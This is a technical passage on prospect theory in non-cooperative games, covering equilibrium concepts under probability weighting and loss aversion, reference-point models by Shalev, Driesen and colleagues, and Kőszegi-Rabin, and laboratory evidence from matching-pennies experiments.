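Keskin proved that mixed-action equilibria exist in finite games, and Phade and Anantharam proved the same for mixed black-box equilibria. Phade and Anantharam take the convex hull of each player's set of best devices, then apply Kakutani's theorem. At the resulting fixed point, each player's overall mixture is a weighted average of best devices, and this average never needs more devices than the player has actions.

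A mixed black-box equilibrium is essentially Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs. CPT values are continuous in the probabilities, so his 1990 theorem already implies that such an equilibrium exists.

In games with sure payoffs, every pure equilibrium is also a mixed-action equilibrium and a black-box equilibrium. Every black-box equilibrium is also a mixed black-box equilibrium, one in which the other players are certain about the device. A mixed-action equilibrium may be none of the other three kinds. Phade and Anantharam give a two-by-two example for every possible overlap.

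When a game includes chance moves, a pure equilibrium under CPT need not be a black-box equilibrium. In Game B, for example, both players joining the venture is a pure equilibrium but not a black-box one.

### A game with no black-box equilibrium

In Phade and Anantharam's counterexample, Ann's payoffs again come first.

| | Bo: Left | Bo: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

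Bo maximises average money. Ann values money linearly from a reference point of zero and uses the weighting function w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.5]. If Bo plays Right with probability q and Ann's device picks Top with probability t, her value is

V = 2w(1 − q) + w(t(1 − q)) + w(1 − tq).

The first term does not depend on her device. The second is the weighted chance of getting 4 instead of 3, and the third is the weighted chance of getting at least 1. A higher t raises the second and lowers the third. The next table gives her value for four choices of t.

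| Chance that Bo plays Right | Top for certain | Top 50% of the time | Top 0.4% of the time | Bottom for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.124 | 2.068 | 2.114 | 2.062 |
| 34% | 2.099 | 2.048 | 2.101 | 2.050 |
| 35% | 2.075 | 2.029 | 2.088 | 2.037 |

When Bo plays Right less than about 34% of the time, Ann's best choice is to play Top for certain. Above that, her best choice jumps to a device that almost always picks Bottom, so an even mixture is never best. She keeps a tiny chance of Top because she greatly overweights the small chance of winning 4.

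Bo, however, will mix only if Ann plays Top exactly half the time. If she plays Top more often, he plays Right for certain, and she then prefers Bottom. If she plays Top less often, he plays Left for certain, and she then prefers Top. So no pair of devices is stable.

The game does have equilibria of the two kinds that rest on beliefs.

| Equilibrium | Chance of Top | Chance of Right |
|---|---|---|
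| Expected-payoff benchmark | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed-action | 50% | 38% |
| Black-box | None | None |
| Mixed black-box | 50% | 34% |

In the mixed black-box equilibrium, Bo thinks Ann is about as likely to have chosen to play Top for certain as to have chosen the device that almost always picks Bottom. Both are best responses for Ann when Bo plays Right 34% of the time.

This counterexample doesn't need an extreme weighting curve, as some others do. With the 1992 curve and linear value, Ann never wants to mix. She switches from Top to Bottom when Bo plays Right about 35% of the time, and there is still no black-box equilibrium. The mixed-action and mixed black-box equilibria coincide in this case because her best devices are the two actions.

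### When a player will mix

In Di Gaetano and colleagues' model, players weight their own mixing probabilities too, so the Nash equilibria are black-box equilibria. The games are two-by-two, and one of a player's actions yields either the best payoff, a₁, or the worst, a₄. The other yields a₂ when the first would yield a₁, and a₃ when the first would yield a₄, with a₁ > a₂ ≥ a₃ > a₄ ≥ 0. These payoffs are already in units of value.

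They replace the 1992 weighting curve with a similar one that is easier to analyse:

- ω(p) = √(αp) for p up to α;
- ω(p) = 1 − √((1 − α)(1 − p)) for p above α.

The curve overweights probabilities below α and underweights those above it. With α = 1/3, it is close to the 1992 curve for gains.

The player's willingness to mix depends on the ratio A = (a₁ − a₂)/(a₃ − a₄), which compares what the riskier action gains in the good case with what it loses in the bad case. If A is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 2 when α is 1/3, the player's best response changes continuously with the opponent's probabilities. If this holds for both players, an equilibrium exists. If A is smaller, the player never strictly prefers to mix, and the best response jumps from one action to the other. A game with no pure equilibrium may then have no equilibrium at all.

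A player may prefer to randomise because the probability weighting curve gives small probabilities too much weight. Mixing in some of the riskier action creates a small chance of the best payoff, but it also makes the worst payoff possible, and the player overweights both. Randomising is therefore attractive only if the best payoff is far enough above the alternative.

Ann's payoffs in the game with no black-box equilibrium have this form, with A = (4 − 3)/(1 − 0) = 1. The condition fails, and Ann refuses to mix with the 1992 curve. In one of Di Gaetano and colleagues' examples, Top gives Ann 6 or 1 and Bottom gives her 3 or 2. With these payoffs for Ann and Bo's payoffs unchanged, A is 3 and the game has a black-box equilibrium. With α = 1/3, Bo plays Left 18% of the time in that equilibrium, compared with 25% if Ann maximised average value.

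The condition does not cover all two-by-two games. In matching pennies with prizes of 4 and 1, neither of Ann's actions pays middling amounts against both of her opponent's actions, so her payoffs are not ranked as the condition requires.

### Leclerc's two equilibria

Philip Leclerc compared two of these concepts in his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Prospect theory preferences in noncooperative game theory*. As Waldner and colleagues present it, his "prospect-theory Nash equilibrium" is a black-box equilibrium, because it requires each player's mixed strategy to be a best response itself. His "equilibrium in beliefs" requires only that the mixture be an average of best mixed strategies, so it corresponds to Crawford's concept and to the mixed black-box equilibrium. Leclerc proved that an equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite game, even if reference points vary continuously with play within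 fixed limits.

In matching pennies with equal prizes, Leclerc found that each player mixes evenly in both kinds of equilibrium. This is Crawford's exception, in which mixing leaves a player's lottery unchanged.

He also analysed the version with prizes of 4 and 1, which Jack Ochs had used in an experiment, and found no prospect-theory Nash equilibrium. He did find an equilibrium in beliefs, in which Ann shows heads half the time and Bo shows heads about 5% of the time. Waldner and colleagues do not state which reference point produces these results.

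A reference point of zero with the 1992 parameters does not produce them. The game then has a black-box equilibrium, in which Bo shows heads 14% of the time, and this is also an equilibrium in beliefs. Leclerc's result must therefore come from a different reference point, different parameters or some other difference in the model. It does not show that prospect theory always removes the equilibrium of this game.

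### Which equilibrium fits which situation

The mixed-action equilibrium suits players who make their own decisions and cannot commit to following a randomising device, such as the vendors choosing between the beach and the market. Each vendor knows where they are going, and only the other vendor is uncertain about it. Crawford observes that a belief-based equilibrium concept also answers the common objection that business people do not randomise.

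Black-box equilibrium suits players who can commit to a random procedure that their opponents know. For example, a tax office might publish its audit rate and let a computer choose which returns to audit, with no official able to change the selection. If the office can commit to such a procedure but keeps the audit rate secret, mixed black-box equilibrium fits better.

Prospect theory can therefore leave a game without an equilibrium when players commit to randomising devices that others know, but not when players choose definite actions or when others are uncertain which device a player has chosen. Pure equilibria can be missing under any theory.

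Di Gaetano and colleagues consider their approach closer to Nash's original definition. They interpret Metzger and Rieger's mixed-action equilibria as a form of equilibrium in beliefs. The two concepts match exactly only if players dislike mixtures or cannot commit to them, because Crawford allows players to use a randomising device when they prefer one.

They do not claim either approach is better in general, but they point out a drawback of relying on beliefs. An equilibrium in beliefs predicts only that each player will choose some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, both heads and tails are best replies, so the prediction allows either choice in a single play. A black-box equilibrium at least specifies the device each player uses, so anyone who can inspect the device can check the prediction.

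## Reference points that depend on the game itself

In most of the games above, each player measured gains and losses from a fixed amount. But people often judge an outcome against what they expected, and what a player expects depends on how everyone plays. Finding an equilibrium then requires solving for the reference points and the strategies together.

To isolate this effect, the examples below leave probabilities unweighted. Unless stated otherwise, value is linear in gains and in losses, and a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. Without loss aversion, every player would therefore maximise their average monetary payoff.

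### Moving a fixed reference point

Ann and Bo drive towards a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can go straight or swerve. The payoffs, in dollars, are those of the game of Chicken.

| | Bo: straight | Bo: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: straight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann: swerve** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

For any fixed reference point, the game has an equilibrium in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight with a probability b that leaves the other indifferent between going straight and swerving.

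With a reference point of 0, no payoff is a loss, and b is 0.50. With a reference point of 1, a crash is a loss. Ann values going straight at −2b + 2(1 − b) and swerving at 1 − b, so b falls to 0.33. Any reference point between 1 and 2 gives the same result. With a reference point of 3, every payoff below the maximum is a loss, so the value function is again linear across all the payoffs and b returns to 0.50.

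### The value of the game as the reference point

*Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev 1997), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, makes the reference point part of the solution. A payoff x counts as x if it is at least the reference point r, and as x − λ(r − x) otherwise. A reference point is consistent with a lottery if the average of these adjusted payoffs equals r. With λ = 1, losses count twice as much as gains, so for an even chance of 4 or nothing, r = ½(4) + ½(0 − r). This gives r = 1.33, although the average payoff is 2. Each lottery has exactly one consistent reference point, because raising r never raises the adjusted average.

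In a loss-aversion equilibrium, each player's reference point is consistent with the lottery they face, and no player gains by switching strategies. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each driver has a reference point of 1.5 and goes straight with probability 0.33.

If two lotteries have the same consistent reference point r, any mixture of them also has an adjusted average of r. These preferences therefore satisfy betweenness, and players don't mind randomising between equally good actions. The preferences can still violate independence. With λ = 1, a player prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 2,667, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, worth 444, to a 25% chance of 3,000, worth 429. Most participants in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment made the same choices, and the model reproduces them without probability weighting. Shalev similarly explains the Allais paradox,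 a pair of choices that violates expected utility.

Shalev's "myopic" players keep their initial reference point, r, when they consider a deviation. "Non-myopic" players recalculate it for each deviation and whenever they learn something before a move. If all players move once and simultaneously, the two rules give the same equilibria, because a deviation's own consistent reference point is above r exactly when its adjusted average, evaluated at r, is above r.

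The rules can differ when a player moves more than once. In one of Shalev's examples, a student can take a job worth 8 or go to business school. Half the time she fails and gets 0. If she succeeds, she can take a Wall Street job worth 21 or try for a PhD, which is equally likely to be worth 40 or 10. With λ = 1, the best plan at the start is business school followed by the PhD, which is worth 8.33, compared with 8 for the first job and 7 for business school followed by Wall Street.

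If she succeeds and keeps her low reference point of 8.33, even the payoff of 10 is a gain, so she carries out her plan. If she updates her reference point, the PhD is worth 20 and she prefers Wall Street. This means no plan is best at both points, so there is no non-myopic equilibrium. Shalev applies Kakutani's theorem to strategies and reference points together to prove that a myopic equilibrium always exists.

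Suppose Ann and Bo want to go out together. If both go to boxing, Ann's payoff is 2 and Bo's is 1. If both go to the ballet, Ann's is 1 and Bo's is 2. If they go to different events, each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, Bo chooses between the events with probabilities that make Ann indifferent between them, so his probabilities change if Ann becomes loss averse.

| | Ann is not loss averse | Ann has λ = 1 |
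|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bo chooses boxing | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Ann's adjusted payoff | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Ann's average payoff | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Bo's average payoff | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Shalev compares adjusted payoffs, and by that measure Ann is worse off and Bo is unaffected. But Ann gains money, because Bo chooses her favourite event more often. In *On loss aversion in bimatrix games*, Driesen, Perea and Peters (2010) object that Shalev's comparison is hard to interpret because it compares the payoffs of players with different utility functions.

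With a third player, greater loss aversion can raise Ann's payoff even by Shalev's measure. In another of his examples, the third player chooses between betting that Bo will play Right and taking a certain 0.45. Taking the certain payment also doubles Ann's prizes. When Ann's λ rises from 1 to 2, Bo has to play Left slightly more often to keep her indifferent. This lowers the bet's adjusted value from 0.457 to 0.443, so the third player takes the certain payment. Ann's adjusted payoff rises from 0.457 to 0.693, while the third player's falls from 0.457 to 0.45.

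Shalev starts from matching pennies with equal prizes of 1 and lets Ann also play riskier versions of heads and tails that pay 2 or −1. All four of her actions have the same average payoff when Bo mixes evenly, so the expected-payoff benchmark has a continuum of equilibria. With loss aversion of λ = 1 for both players, only the equilibrium in which Ann never uses the riskier actions remains.

If Ann's extra action instead pays her a certain 0.4 and Bo a certain 2, the benchmark has one equilibrium, in which she never takes that action. With λ = 1, she values a 50% chance of winning 1 at 0.33, so she takes the certain 0.4. The game then has a continuum of equilibria in which Bo shows heads with a probability between 3/7 and 4/7. Ordinary risk aversion could cause either change, so neither is evidence of a moving reference point.

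### Cautious reference points

Driesen and colleagues study two-player games without chance moves. They call Shalev's myopic concept a "fixed point" equilibrium and see two drawbacks in it: a player's reference point can differ between equilibria of the same game, and it depends heavily on exact beliefs about the opponent. They propose two alternatives:

- In a **maximin** equilibrium, Ann's reference point is the most she can guarantee with a single action against the actions that Bo plays with positive probability.
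- In a **safety-level** equilibrium, it is the highest adjusted average she can guarantee by mixing, whatever Bo does.

In matching pennies with prizes of 4 and 1, Ann's maximin reference point is 0, because either action might earn her nothing. Her safety level is 0.59.

Safety-level equilibria always exist, but maximin equilibria may not. In the following game, Ann has λ = 1 and Bo is not loss averse.

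| | Bo: Left | Bo: Middle | Bo: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: Centre** | 1, 2 | 8, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | −1, 1 |

If Ann's reference point is 0, the only equilibrium has her mixing evenly between Top and Centre and Bo mixing evenly between Left and Middle. Bo never plays Right in this equilibrium, so Bottom guarantees Ann 4, and her reference point should be 4. With a reference point of 4, the only equilibrium has both players using all three actions equally often. Bo now sometimes plays Right, so the most Ann can guarantee is 0, and her reference point should be 0 again. Driesen and colleagues prove that such a cycle cannot happen if either player has at most two actions.

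The cause is a jump. Ann's reference point changes from 4 to 0 as soon as Right has any probability, however small. Metzger and Rieger's one-player example, described earlier, has no best mixture for the same reason. With a gain of z worth √z, any positive probability p of the smaller payoff gives the player a value of 1 − p, but at p = 0 the value drops to 0. (The paper prints −2, but the conclusion is the same.)

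Loss aversion also complicates the deletion of dominated actions. Driesen and colleagues give a player one action that pays 5 or 0, another that pays 0 or 5, and a third that always pays 2. An even mixture of the first two averages 2.5, so it dominates the third. With λ = 1 and a reference point of 2, the zeros count as −2 and the mixture averages only 1.5, less than the third action's 2. An analyst who does not yet know the reference point can delete an action only if the mixture dominates it at every reference point from the action's lowest payoff to the mixture's highest.

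To avoid comparing different utility functions, Driesen and colleagues consider a game of matching pennies, with prizes of 4 and 1, in which neither player is loss averse but Bo wrongly believes that Ann is. With either the fixed-point or the safety-level reference point, Bo would show heads 26% of the time instead of 20%. If Ann keeps mixing evenly, her average earnings rise from 0.80 to 0.89.

Bo's mistake can also hurt Ann. Suppose his prize is 9 when she shows heads and he shows tails, and still 1 when she shows tails and he shows heads. In equilibrium, Ann shows heads only 10% of the time, and Bo's mistake lowers her earnings from 0.80 to 0.77. She benefits from the mistake only if, given her mixture, she earns more when Bo shows heads than when he shows tails. Bo's average payoff doesn't change, because Ann's mixture leaves him indifferent.

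### A whole lottery as the reference point

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare what they get with everything they thought they might get. Dato, Grunewald and Müller (2015), in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction*, apply this idea to finite games. A player's utility is

U = average of x + average of μ(x − y),

where x is drawn from the lottery the player actually faces and y, independently, from the lottery they expected. The function μ adds η for each dollar of gain and subtracts κ for each dollar of loss, with κ greater than η. In the paper's illustrations, η is 1 and κ is 3. Including the payoff itself, a dollar gained is then worth 2 and a dollar lost costs 4, so losses again count twice as much.

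There are two kinds of equilibrium, depending on when expectations form. In a **personal** Nash equilibrium, players form plans in advance, and each is willing to carry out their plan given the expectations it created. In a **choice-acclimating** Nash equilibrium, expectations adjust to whatever a player chooses, so each player evaluates each action as if they had expected to take it all along.

Suppose there are no chance moves and everyone plays a pure strategy. If expectations are fixed, a player who expects the best available payoff has no reason to switch, since a lower payoff would also disappoint them. A player who expects less would switch, gaining both money and a pleasant surprise. If expectations adjust to the choice, there are no surprises and only the payoff matters. Both concepts therefore give the same pure-strategy equilibria as Nash equilibrium.

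This result requires payoffs of a single kind. Suppose Ann expects fish worth 5 dollars to her and could switch to an action that pays 6 dollars in cash. If she counts fish and cash separately, switching is worth 6 + 6 − 15 = −3 to her (the cash, plus the gain in cash, minus three times the loss of fish), while staying is worth 5. Dato and colleagues show that personal equilibrium, unlike choice-acclimating equilibrium, can therefore include combinations of pure strategies that are not Nash equilibria, even without risk.

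**Plans and chance moves.** In Game A, the safe job pays 45 dollars and the joint venture offers an even chance of 100 or nothing. If Ann expects to join the venture and does so, her average payoff is 50, but comparing the possible outcomes lowers her utility by 50, to 0. If she expects to join but takes the safe job, she feels a gain of 22.5 relative to the chance of nothing and a loss of 82.5 relative to the chance of 100, so her utility is 45 + 22.5 − 82.5 = −15. She therefore stays with the venture, and both-Joint is a personal equilibrium. It is not a choice-acclimating equilibrium, because if she also adjusts her expectations to the safe job, her utility from that job is 45, which is more than the 0 she gets from the venture.

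**Mixed plans.** In Chicken, a player whose expectations are fixed gets attached to their plan. If Bo goes straight with probability b, Ann is indifferent between her actions only if she expects to go straight with probability

a = (3b − 1) / [1 − 2b(1 − b)].

If Bo goes straight with probability b = 40%, her only credible mixed plan is to go straight with probability a = 38%. If she expects to go straight more often than that, she prefers to do so for certain, and if she expects to do so less often, she prefers to swerve. Dato and colleagues use "decisiveness" to mean that a player has at most one credible mixed plan over a given set of actions, unless some of those actions are redundant. When b rises to 45%, she is still willing to mix, but a rises to 69%. They call this continued willingness to mix "adaptiveness". Under expected utility, she would accept any mixture at b = 50% and none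 at other values of b.

Each driver goes straight 40% of the time in the mixed personal equilibrium. If each went straight 50% of the time, going straight and swerving would have the same average payoff, but going straight would be riskier.

A player with choice-acclimating expectations generally refuses to mix. With η = 1 and κ = 3, the utility of a lottery is its average minus the average difference between two independent draws from it. Mixing two lotteries generally lowers utility because it adds the differences between them to the differences within each one. When Bo goes straight 19% of the time, Ann values each of her actions at 1.50 but an even mixture of them at 1.15. Chicken therefore has two choice-acclimating equilibria, both pure, and matching pennies with unequal prizes has none. Matching pennies with equal prizes is again the exception.

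The 2015 paper proves that personal equilibria exist in two-by-two games and in games where everyone has a weakly dominant action. In the journal version, Dato, Grunewald and colleagues (2017) extend this result to all the finite games they study. If mixtures represent only what others believe, as in the previous section, both kinds of equilibrium always exist. Chicken then has a third choice-acclimating equilibrium, in which each driver expects the other to go straight with probability 0.19.

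**Dominant actions.** A combination of weakly dominant actions is always the only personal equilibrium. For choice-acclimating players, Dato and colleagues prove this only when κ − η is at most 1. Their own illustrations use 2, at which a player would refuse a free ticket with a 30% chance of 100 dollars, because it would be worth 30 − 42 = −12.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin argue in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that some real choices have a similar explanation. Standard theory predicts that participants in a common procedure for matching people to places will rank their options honestly, but they often submit rankings that give up small chances of good outcomes.

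### How the predictions differ

The next table compares the models in three games, with losses counting twice as much as gains. It gives the mixed equilibrium of Chicken and of matching pennies with prizes of 4 and 1. For the venture in Game A, it gives the highest safe payment at which both players choosing Joint is an equilibrium.

| Reference point | Chicken: each driver goes straight | Matching pennies: Bo shows heads | Game A: highest safe payment |
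|---|---|---|---|
| None (average money) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50 |
| Value of the game (Shalev) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 33 |
| Maximin | 0.33 | 0.20 | not covered |
| Safety level | 0.33 | 0.26 | not covered |
| Expected lottery, personal | 0.40 | 0.24 | 50 |
| Expected lottery, choice-acclimating | none | none | 0 |

In games with no chance moves and a single kind of payoff, all the models keep the pure Nash equilibria and differ only in the mixed ones. With a chance move, they also differ in the pure equilibria. For example, when the safe payment is 45, both-Joint is a personal equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium in Shalev's model or a choice-acclimating equilibrium. None of the models makes both-Joint an equilibrium in Game B, where the venture is a 1% chance of 1,000 dollars, because that equilibrium depends on probability weighting.

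The differences in matching pennies are probably too small to distinguish the models in an experiment. Game A offers a sharper test. An experimenter could tell some participants about the venture well in advance, so that they come to expect it, and surprise others with the choice. If people behave as in personal equilibrium, those who had planned on the venture should be more willing to turn down 45 dollars. An experimenter could also raise the probability of an opponent's action from zero to 1%, which can change a maximin reference point a lot but should barely affect one based on the value of the game.

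Researchers can test these models outside games by measuring people's attitudes to mixtures of lotteries. Kawanaka (2023) shows in *Mixture Attitudes of Expectation-Based Loss Aversion* that choice-acclimating players must dislike mixtures, whatever the exact form of their utility. The same holds for players who choose their favourite among the plans they would carry out (preferred personal equilibrium). Shalev's players, by contrast, are indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries. Neither prediction fits everyone, since the early experiments that Crawford reviewed found some people who liked mixtures and others who disliked them.

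Differences between people can also hide the effect of expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that a change in expectations will have opposite effects on people who are loss averse and people who weigh gains more heavily. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* reports an experiment and an exact replication in which the effect did depend on participants' attitudes to gains and losses, and the model's central predictions held once the analysis separated the two types. This may explain why earlier tests that assumed everyone was loss averse gave inconsistent results.

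## What experiments and simulations show

In matching pennies with prizes of 4 and 1, Bo should show heads 20% of the time if players maximise average money, 23% if their value function is curved, and 12% under CPT, which adds probability weighting to that curvature. In experiments, people in Bo's position show heads about a third of the time, so probability weighting moves the prediction away from what people do in this game.

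### Matching pennies in the laboratory

*Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (Ochs, 1995) studied three versions of the game, in which Ann's prize for two heads was 1, 4 or 9 and every other prize was 1. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role and meeting opponents at random. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the design.

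In every mixed-action equilibrium of these games, Ann shows heads half the time. But Ochs's subjects in Ann's role showed heads more often when her prize for heads was larger. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) gives the frequencies for the version with a prize of 4.

| Rounds | Ann shows heads | Bo shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 17–32 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 33–48 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
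| 49–52 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Over these 52 rounds, Ann showed heads 56% of the time and Bo 35%. Bo's frequency drifted towards 20% but did not reach it.

Ochs paid players in lottery tickets, each of which raised the chance of winning a cash prize. This complicates the comparison with CPT. If players multiply through all the probabilities, every choice reduces to a single chance of winning one prize, and any increasing weighting function ranks a higher chance above a lower one. CPT players would then have the same equilibrium as players who maximise average money, with Bo at 20%. CPT predicts 12% only if players treat the tickets as money.

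A later experiment by Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber avoided the problem because it stated the payoffs in cents. With prizes of 40 and 10 cents, Bo showed heads 31% of the time in one session and 34% in the other.

### Noise in players' choices

One explanation is that people make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into an equilibrium concept. In the usual version, Ann shows heads with probability

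exp(V_H/μ) / [exp(V_H/μ) + exp(V_T/μ)],

where V_H and V_T are the values of heads and tails to her, and μ measures the noise. Bo follows the same kind of rule, and each player's values reflect the other's actual, noisy behaviour. As μ approaches zero, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Noise in the players' choices explains why Ann's own prize matters. With noise, Bo shows tails more than half the time only if tails pays him more, which requires Ann to show heads more than half the time. Ann does that only if heads pays her more, which requires Bo to show heads more than 20% of the time. Both predictions match the data.

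A model with noise alone overstates the effect, however. In Turocy's fitted equilibria, Ann shows heads 62% and 61% of the time in the first two blocks, but the observed rates were 53% and 57%. Goeree and colleagues conclude that players undervalue the large prize, as risk-averse players would.

How far play departs from Nash also depends on the experimental procedure. Friedman and Zhao (2021) found in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?* that Nash mixtures predict behaviour relatively well when each player faces the average choice of the whole population instead of one random opponent. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects chose their probabilities directly but still ended up far from the mixed equilibrium, while quantal response equilibrium predicted their average choices well.

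### A safe and a risky choice

Goeree and colleagues designed a game to separate risk aversion from noise. Each player has a safe action and a risky one. Payoffs are in cents, with Ann's listed first.

| | Bo: safe | Bo: risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: safe** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Ann: risky** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If both players maximise average money, Ann plays safe 53% of the time and Bo plays risky 53% of the time. Noise cannot lower Bo's figure below 50%. He would play risky less than half the time only if the safe action paid him more, which requires Ann to play safe more than 53% of the time. But she would do that only if Bo played risky more than 53% of the time, which is a contradiction.

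In six sessions with 68 people, those in Bo's role chose risky only 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every session. Those in Ann's role chose safe 47% of the time. Goeree and colleagues fitted a model with noise and the utility function x^(1−r), where a larger r means more risk aversion. They estimated r at 0.44 in this game, 0.42 in Ochs's games and 0.43 in those of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber.

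A good fit to a single game like this one is weak evidence, because the model has two free parameters and only two frequencies to match. The agreement between the three estimates of r is stronger evidence. It also suggests that Ochs's lottery tickets did not remove the effects of risk aversion.

The next table compares equilibria without noise with the observed frequencies. The fourth and fifth columns use the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero. The sixth uses unweighted probabilities and the utility function x^0.57 (r = 0.43).

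| Game | Choice | Average money | Expected utility with v | CPT | Utility x^0.57 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies, prizes 40 and 10 | Bo: heads | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | Ann: heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Pennies, prizes 90 and 10 | Bo: heads | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | Ann: heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Safe or risky | Bo: risky | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
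| | Ann: safe | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

A model with strong curvature comes close to matching Bo's behaviour in all three games. Matching Ann's behaviour also requires adding noise to the model. Cumulative prospect theory matches Bo's behaviour well in the safe-or-risky game but poorly in both versions of matching pennies.

### Telling curvature from weighting

Probability weighting is hard to identify from play. In the safe-or-risky game, CPT and strong curvature predict almost the same frequencies, and moderate noise would raise CPT's prediction for Ann to about 50% while leaving Bo's at 34%.

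Choices between lotteries also fail to distinguish CPT from expected utility with the utility function x^0.57. The same subjects made ten choices between a safe lottery (200 or 160 cents) and a risky one (370 or 10 cents), with the chance of the better payoff rising from 10% to 100%. Someone who maximises average money would take the safe lottery four times. Both CPT and the utility function x^0.57 predict six safe choices, which was the most common number, made by 32% of the subjects.

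In matching pennies with a reference point of zero, Bo's frequency depends only on the ratio α/γ, so it cannot be used to estimate α and γ separately. The observed frequencies imply a ratio of about 0.54, far below the 1.44 from the 1992 estimates. A ratio of 0.54 could come from either unweighted probabilities (γ = 1) and an α of 0.54, or the usual γ of 0.61 and an α of 0.33.

Together, the games favour curvature with little or no weighting, provided that the different groups of subjects had similar preferences. In the safe-or-risky game, Bo played risky 35% of the time. The version without weighting predicts 36%, and the version with weighting predicts 10%. Enough noise would raise the 10% to 35%, but Ann would then play safe about 60% of the time instead of 47%.

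Goeree and colleagues also fitted a model with noise and probability weighting but no utility curvature. It fit Ochs's data almost as well as risk aversion did, with a log-likelihood of −2,075.1 compared with −2,071.9. But the estimated weighting parameter, which should be below 1 if people overweight small probabilities, was 1.32 with a standard error of 0.09, so the fitted players underweight them. The model differed slightly from CPT in that it weighted the probability of one of the opponent's actions and gave the other action the remaining weight.

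Loss aversion could account for part of the gap. If Ann's reference point is 10 cents, CPT predicts that Bo shows heads 25% of the time when Ann's large prize is 40 cents, and 12% when it is 90 cents. These figures are still below the observed 33% and 23%, but closer than those for a reference point of zero. Players cannot lose money in any of these games, and Goeree and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to losses or large gains.

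Noise can also make a model hard to test. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, even under strong assumptions about the errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that this does not hold if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, as applications usually assume. The model then rules out some behaviour, such as Bo playing risky less than half the time, so data can contradict it.

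Estimates of probability weighting from play in games are much rarer than estimates from choices between lotteries. The experiments above also lack chance moves, so they can't show whether prospect theory creates or removes pure equilibria. Game A and Game B would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could tell each player that their partner has committed to the joint venture, then see whether they prefer the safe job to an even chance of 100 dollars, and whether they prefer a 1% chance of 1,000 dollars to the safe job. This would test for the reversals that the predicted changes in equilibria depend on, without having to estimate players' beliefs about their partners.

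### Whether probability weighting can pay

Misjudging fixed odds can only lower a person's average payoff, but in a game, a player's preferences can also change how opponents behave. *Evolutionary stability of prospect theory preferences* (Rieger, 2014) shows that in some two-by-two games, a population of players who weight probabilities is stable against players who weight them less. *Summary of the Paper Evolutionary Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (Westin, 2010) presents an example from an earlier version of Rieger's paper.

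| | Bo: Left | Bo: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 4, 2 | −2, 3 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

People meet in pairs and are equally likely to play as Ann or as Bo. They choose using weighted probabilities, but their reproductive success depends on their average payoffs, calculated with the true probabilities. If neither player weights probabilities, Ann plays Top and Bo plays Left, each with probability 2/3.

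Now suppose Ann weights each of Bo's actions separately, using the 1992 curve for gains throughout. Top is risky for her, and she is indifferent between her two actions only when the weight on Left is twice the weight on Right. Because the curve shrinks the difference between the weights of likely and unlikely events, Bo has to play Left 76% of the time to make her indifferent. Both of Ann's actions have higher payoffs when Bo plays Left, so she benefits from her bias. If Bo has the same bias, Ann has to play Top 76% of the time, which benefits him.

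Averaged over the two roles, a player with this bias earns 2.27 and an unbiased player earns 2.00, whichever type they meet. Unbiased newcomers therefore cannot invade a biased population, but players with a stronger bias could, because they would earn even more. For this reason, Rieger calls such preferences "(semi-)evolutionarily stable".

The biased players' advantage depends on opponents adjusting to each player's preferences. If unbiased newcomers were rare and nobody could recognise them, everyone they met would continue to play Top or Left 76% of the time. The newcomers would then always choose Top as Ann and Right as Bo, and would average 2.41, compared with 2.27 for the biased players. The advantage also depends on the game, since weighting lowers Ann's average earnings in matching pennies with prizes of 4 and 1.

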